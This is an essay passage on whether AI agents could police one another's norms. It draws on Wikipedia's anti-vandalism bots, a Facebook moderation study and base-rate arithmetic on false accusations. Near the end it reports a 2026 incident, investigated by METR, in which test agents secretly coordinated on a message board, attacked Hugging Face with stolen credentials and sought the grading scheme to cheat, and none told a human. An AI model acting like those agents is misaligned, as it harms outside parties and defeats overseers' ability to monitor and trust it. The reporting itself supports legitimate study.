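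Judging by the rents, large harms can go unnoticed as well as trivial ones. A tenant paying an extra $70 a month would have lost $840 a year but seen only an ordinary rent increase. Her agent could have compared her rent with other tenants' and told her that it was high, but the data that explained why belonged to RealPage and the landlords.

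## Automated enforcement in use, and its errors

A website's operator can detect harm far more easily than a tenant can, because everything people do on the site passes through its computers. Wikipedia and Facebook have long used software to find violations of their rules and respond within seconds. Hanson expects other people's robots to be similarly watchful, so these two sites partly test his prediction. But their software was less capable than what he has in mind. Wikipedia's best-known bot dates from 2010 and the Facebook data from 2022, so both predate today's language models, which are much better at reading a remark in context.

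### Wikipedia's bots

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, so vandals regularly insert insults or delete whole pages. In 2006, some added references to the cartoon character Squidward across the encyclopedia. A volunteer administrator called Tawker wrote a bot that removed new edits containing text that suggested vandalism.

A later bot, ClueBot, scored each edit. The Verge Today's *This machine kills trolls* describes its rules about profanity, grammar and personal attacks. Blanking a page counted against an edit, and it counted in the edit's favour if the editor had a long record. The bot corrected more than 21,000 acts of vandalism in its first two months.

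Its successor, ClueBot NG, uses machine learning to recognise vandalism and revert it, restoring the page to its earlier state. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) reports that it did this more than 40,000 times a month, and that half of the reverts came within five seconds. It caught only the most blatant vandalism and left the rest to people.

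Reverting vandalism hardly punishes the vandal, but it removes nearly all the benefit, since few people will see a joke that lasts five seconds. This remedy works only for acts that somebody can undo. A cashier could send Robbie to the back of the queue, but if it walked past someone having a heart attack, nobody could undo that.

In the first half of 2011, ClueBot NG went offline four times, for days or weeks at a time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) used these outages as natural experiments. While the bot was down, bad edits took almost twice as long to revert and a smaller share of edits was reverted, but other bots and volunteers eventually dealt with the remaining bad edits.

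This mildly supports Hanson's view, because other enforcers filled the gap. But Wikipedia's volunteers give their time because they care about the encyclopedia. An agent whose owner only reads Wikipedia would have no reason to help as long as others did the work.

### What happened to newcomers

Enforcement also affected people who meant well. Halfaker and colleagues sampled newcomers who joined between 2001 and 2011 and had experienced editors judge their first edits without seeing the dates. Among newcomers who seemed to be trying to help, 6.1% had an edit reverted in their first session in the first half of 2006. A year later, 18.2% did. Over the same period, the share of this group still editing after two months fell from 25.6% to 11.7%. The proportion of well-meaning newcomers had stayed fairly steady since 2006, so an influx of vandals can't explain the change.

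In the University of Minnesota's *Wikipedia inadvertently causing its own decline in participation*, Halfaker complains of an "impersonal wall of semi-automated rejection". His data suggest that reverted edits explain only part of the decline. The share of newcomers who had an edit reverted rose by about 12 in every 100. If all of these additional people left, and a quarter of them would otherwise have stayed, reverts account for a loss of about 3 newcomers per 100, but the actual fall was about 14. Deleted articles and complicated rules may explain some of the rest.

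Software can explain only part of even that smaller loss. None of the reverts of well-meaning newcomers in 2006 involved automated tools, and 40% did in 2010, but most of the fall in retention came before the end of 2007, when ClueBot NG did not yet exist. Newcomers seemed less likely to stay after a revert made with a tool than after one made by hand, but for the well-meaning group this result is only just statistically significant.

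The clearer problem was that newcomers often had nobody to discuss a revert with. By custom, someone whose edit is reverted can raise it on the article's discussion page. Halfaker and colleagues counted how often the experienced editor who made the revert replied there.

| How the editor made the revert | Newcomers who got a reply |
|---|---|
| By hand (2010) | 56% |
| With Twinkle, which adds buttons to the ordinary page | 53% |
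| With Huggle, which lines up suspect edits for one-click rejection | 7% |
| Automatically, by one of the main bots | None |

Twinkle's users replied almost as often as people working by hand, so using software doesn't have to prevent discussion. Huggle may discourage replies by hurrying its users on to the next edit, or it may attract people who dislike discussion. There were also 918 newcomers who tried to discuss a revert with software that could not reply. A language model could now reply politely to all of them, but that would help only if it could also change the decision.

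### Facebook comments just above the line

Wikipedia's outages show what bots do for the encyclopedia but not whether they change how people behave. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied that question with 412 million comments by American adults on Facebook. (Cheng works for Meta, which owns Facebook.)

Facebook's software scored each comment from 0 to 1 on how likely it was to break the rule against violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hid the comment from anyone who had not chosen to see all comments. Above a higher threshold, it deleted the comment, warned the author, and also suspended recent offenders for a day.

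Facebook is much more likely to delete a comment that scores just above the deletion threshold than one just below it, even though the two are almost the same. Comparing the later behaviour of the people who wrote them is therefore rather like an experiment that deletes comments at random. Because users' reports and other systems also affect what Facebook deletes, we divide the difference in behaviour by the difference in the chance of deletion. Suppose crossing the threshold raises the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points and is followed by 0.06 fewer violations per person. The estimated effect of a deletion is then 0.06 ÷ 0.5, or 0.12 fewer violations.

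That is about what Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found for first-time offenders over the following week. People just below the threshold had an average of 0.23 further comments hidden or deleted, so deletion roughly halved later violations. People whose comments were deleted also posted 4.6 fewer comments, from an average of 13, so violations per comment fell by about a quarter. Over four weeks, the drop in violations was still statistically clear, but the drop in posting was not.

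In threads that had 20 comments or fewer when the rule-breaking comment appeared, deleting it also led to about 0.9 fewer violations by other people. Longer threads showed no clear effect. Removing an insult early may stop others from replying with insults.

Hiding comments made no detectable difference to later violations. Facebook warned users only when it deleted a comment, so users may not have noticed when it hid one, and then hiding couldn't have deterred them. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest another explanation, that hiding might work better at a different threshold. They also point out that Facebook was already hiding many of the comments just below the deletion threshold, so the study compares deletion with hiding and may understate deletion's effect.

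The results support the idea that quick, automatic and fairly mild sanctions can improve behaviour. But the study counts a violation only when Facebook acts against it, so someone who learned to write threats that the software missed would appear to have reformed. Most angry commenters probably don't try to evade the software, but a loyal agent would whenever it benefited its owner.

### When most accusations are false

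Suppose an enforcer watches 100,000 acts, of which 100 are violations. Its detector catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the 99,900 innocent acts. The enforcer then makes 95 correct accusations and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of its accusations are correct.

Changing one number at a time shows which improvements help.

| Violations | Violations caught | Innocent acts flagged | Accusations that are correct |
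|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 0.01% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 1% | 1% |

Cutting false alarms makes accusations far more reliable, but catching the last few violators barely helps. In the bottom row, accusations become less reliable as people behave better, as they did in the experiments with faulty records.

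Even the detector in the top row would deter a loyal agent. If a violation gains Harriet 2 and each accusation carries a penalty of 3, the average penalty is 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 for violating and only 0.03 for behaving well, so Robbie will behave. But innocent people would bear about ten times as much in total penalties as violators, 2,997 against 285. A household whose agent carried out 1,000 transactions a year could expect about ten false accusations. It could tolerate having a comment deleted each time, but not having shops stop serving it.

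Appeals can correct many of these errors. If a second detector, equally accurate but with unrelated errors, checked all 1,094 accusations, it would uphold about 90 of the correct ones and 10 of the false ones, so 90% of the upheld accusations would be correct. But if the second detector ran on the same model and made the same mistakes, it would uphold all 999 false accusations.

Appeals also need some protection from abuse, because Robbie would contest every sanction, deserved or not, if appealing took no effort. A deposit refunded only after a successful appeal would discourage this, but it would also discourage innocent people who doubted that anyone would believe them.

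### Enforcing every rule every time

A detector that never made a mistake would cause other problems, which legal scholars discuss as "perfect enforcement." Many penalties are set high because many violations go undetected. If every violation is detected but the fine for a harm of 100 stays at 10,000, each violator pays a hundred times the harm.

Rules also rely on the people who enforce them to make sensible exceptions. A police officer may let off a driver who is speeding to hospital with a bleeding child, but a speed camera measures only speed. Today's AI models could take such reasons into account, but they would have to judge whether the reasons were true.

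Bad norms are a more serious worry, because imperfect enforcement can let people find out that a norm is wrong. A shopkeeper under pressure to turn some customers away can still serve them quietly if some of his neighbours don't notice or don't care. If the neighbours' agents reported every such sale, he might have to stop, and other people would not see that serving everyone does no harm.

Perfect enforcement would also require a lot of surveillance. In the example above, the enforcer has to watch 100,000 acts to find 100 violations, so 999 of every 1,000 acts it records are innocent. Facebook can already see the comments on its site, but Hanson's robots would have to watch queues, streets and private dealings, and each owner's agent might keep its own recording. Most of the privacy loss would fall on people who never broke a norm.

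### What agents did when other agents broke the rules

On Wikipedia, bots often revert other bots. GroupLens' *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?* explains that these reverts are often routine maintenance, and that a well-known paper was wrong to treat them as signs of conflict. Frequent reverts therefore don't by themselves show that bots police one another. An incident in July 2026 shows more directly what agents do when they know that others are breaking the rules.

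OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, intending each to work alone. Some had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most were trying to find out how the test would be marked so that they could cheat.

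Two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that more than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for some hours when the attack spread soon joined in. Many of the 500 agents that did not join seem not to have been active on the board at the time, so the report does not show that all 500 stood aside in protest.

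Many agents knew the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One agent called it malicious and refused to take part. Another decided not to shut down or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen credentials. A third acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and carried on, reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

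None of the agents told a human. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered doing so. They decided that reporting wasn't their job or that they had no way to do it, and none looked for a way. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, as though the other agents were the proper authority. In the whistleblowing experiments, models reported more often when their instructions encouraged them to act morally, so a reporting channel and a clear instruction to use it might have helped.

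The agents enforced some norms on one another. They used messages such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to stop others from interfering with shared work. When one agent asked permission to email a real person for access to some data, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating somebody into giving access), and the first agent dropped the plan. After a case of mistaken identity on the board, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them.

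But these controls often failed. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. Apart from the veto on the email, the controls mostly protected the agents' joint projects and did little for people outside the group. The pricing cartels in the vending-machine simulations had the same fault.

Hanson finds it surprising that the agents did not leave the work to others. METR noticed no such free riding. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, occasionally after others had pressed them to keep a promise. Agents can therefore coordinate on a large scale and make sacrifices for one another without anyone setting up a system for it.

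This was much easier for them than it would be for agents with different owners. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the same internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. They had similar tasks and were trying to fool the same marking system. An OpenAI researcher also said that some training had taught agents to collaborate. Agents serving rival florists would have less in common and more reason to report one another.

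METR's evidence has gaps. METR had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The AI readers made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. METR also checked some questions about ethics in only 10 to 30 transcripts, so more agents may have refused than it found. But it would probably have noticed a large number of reports to humans.

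Hugging Face eventually locked out the agents that were still active, after many others had already stopped running. The company controlled the machines under attack, so it did not need any agent to object.

### One enforcer or many

Meta has the same advantage on Facebook. It writes the rules, runs the detector and can delete any comment, so enforcement doesn't depend on whether other users care. It also has a business reason to pay for moderation, because abuse drives people away. A supermarket could similarly enforce its own queue by telling cashiers not to serve Robbie out of turn.

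Hanson describes many agents that watch one another with nobody in charge. Facebook's results show that automatic sanctions can change behaviour once somebody has decided to impose them, but not that agents with separate owners would agree on the rules or bother to enforce them. Wikipedia comes closer to Hanson's description because volunteers write the bots and share the work, but they do so on a single site with common rules and administrators who can block an account.

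Having many enforcers has some advantages. A single company may ignore violations that make it money, as the Federal Trade Commission alleges Ticketmaster did with resold tickets. A large group of agents is harder to buy off, and if one fails, others can take over, as happened on Wikipedia.

A crowd could also be more accurate than one enforcer if several members had to agree before punishing anyone. Suppose 20 agents watch Harriet and each has a 1% chance of wrongly accusing her of a particular act. If any one of them can sanction her alone, the chance that she is punished unfairly is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. That chance falls to 1.7% if two must agree and to 0.1% if three must, and the agents would still almost never miss a real violation. But this, like an appeal to a second detector, works only if the agents' mistakes are unrelated.

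Harriet would also find it harder to clear her name. If Facebook wrongly deletes her comment, she can appeal, and one decision can correct the mistake. But she may have to persuade a thousand florists' agents one at a time if each has saved a false report about her. Each florist would lose only one customer by ignoring her, so few would have much reason to look at her evidence.
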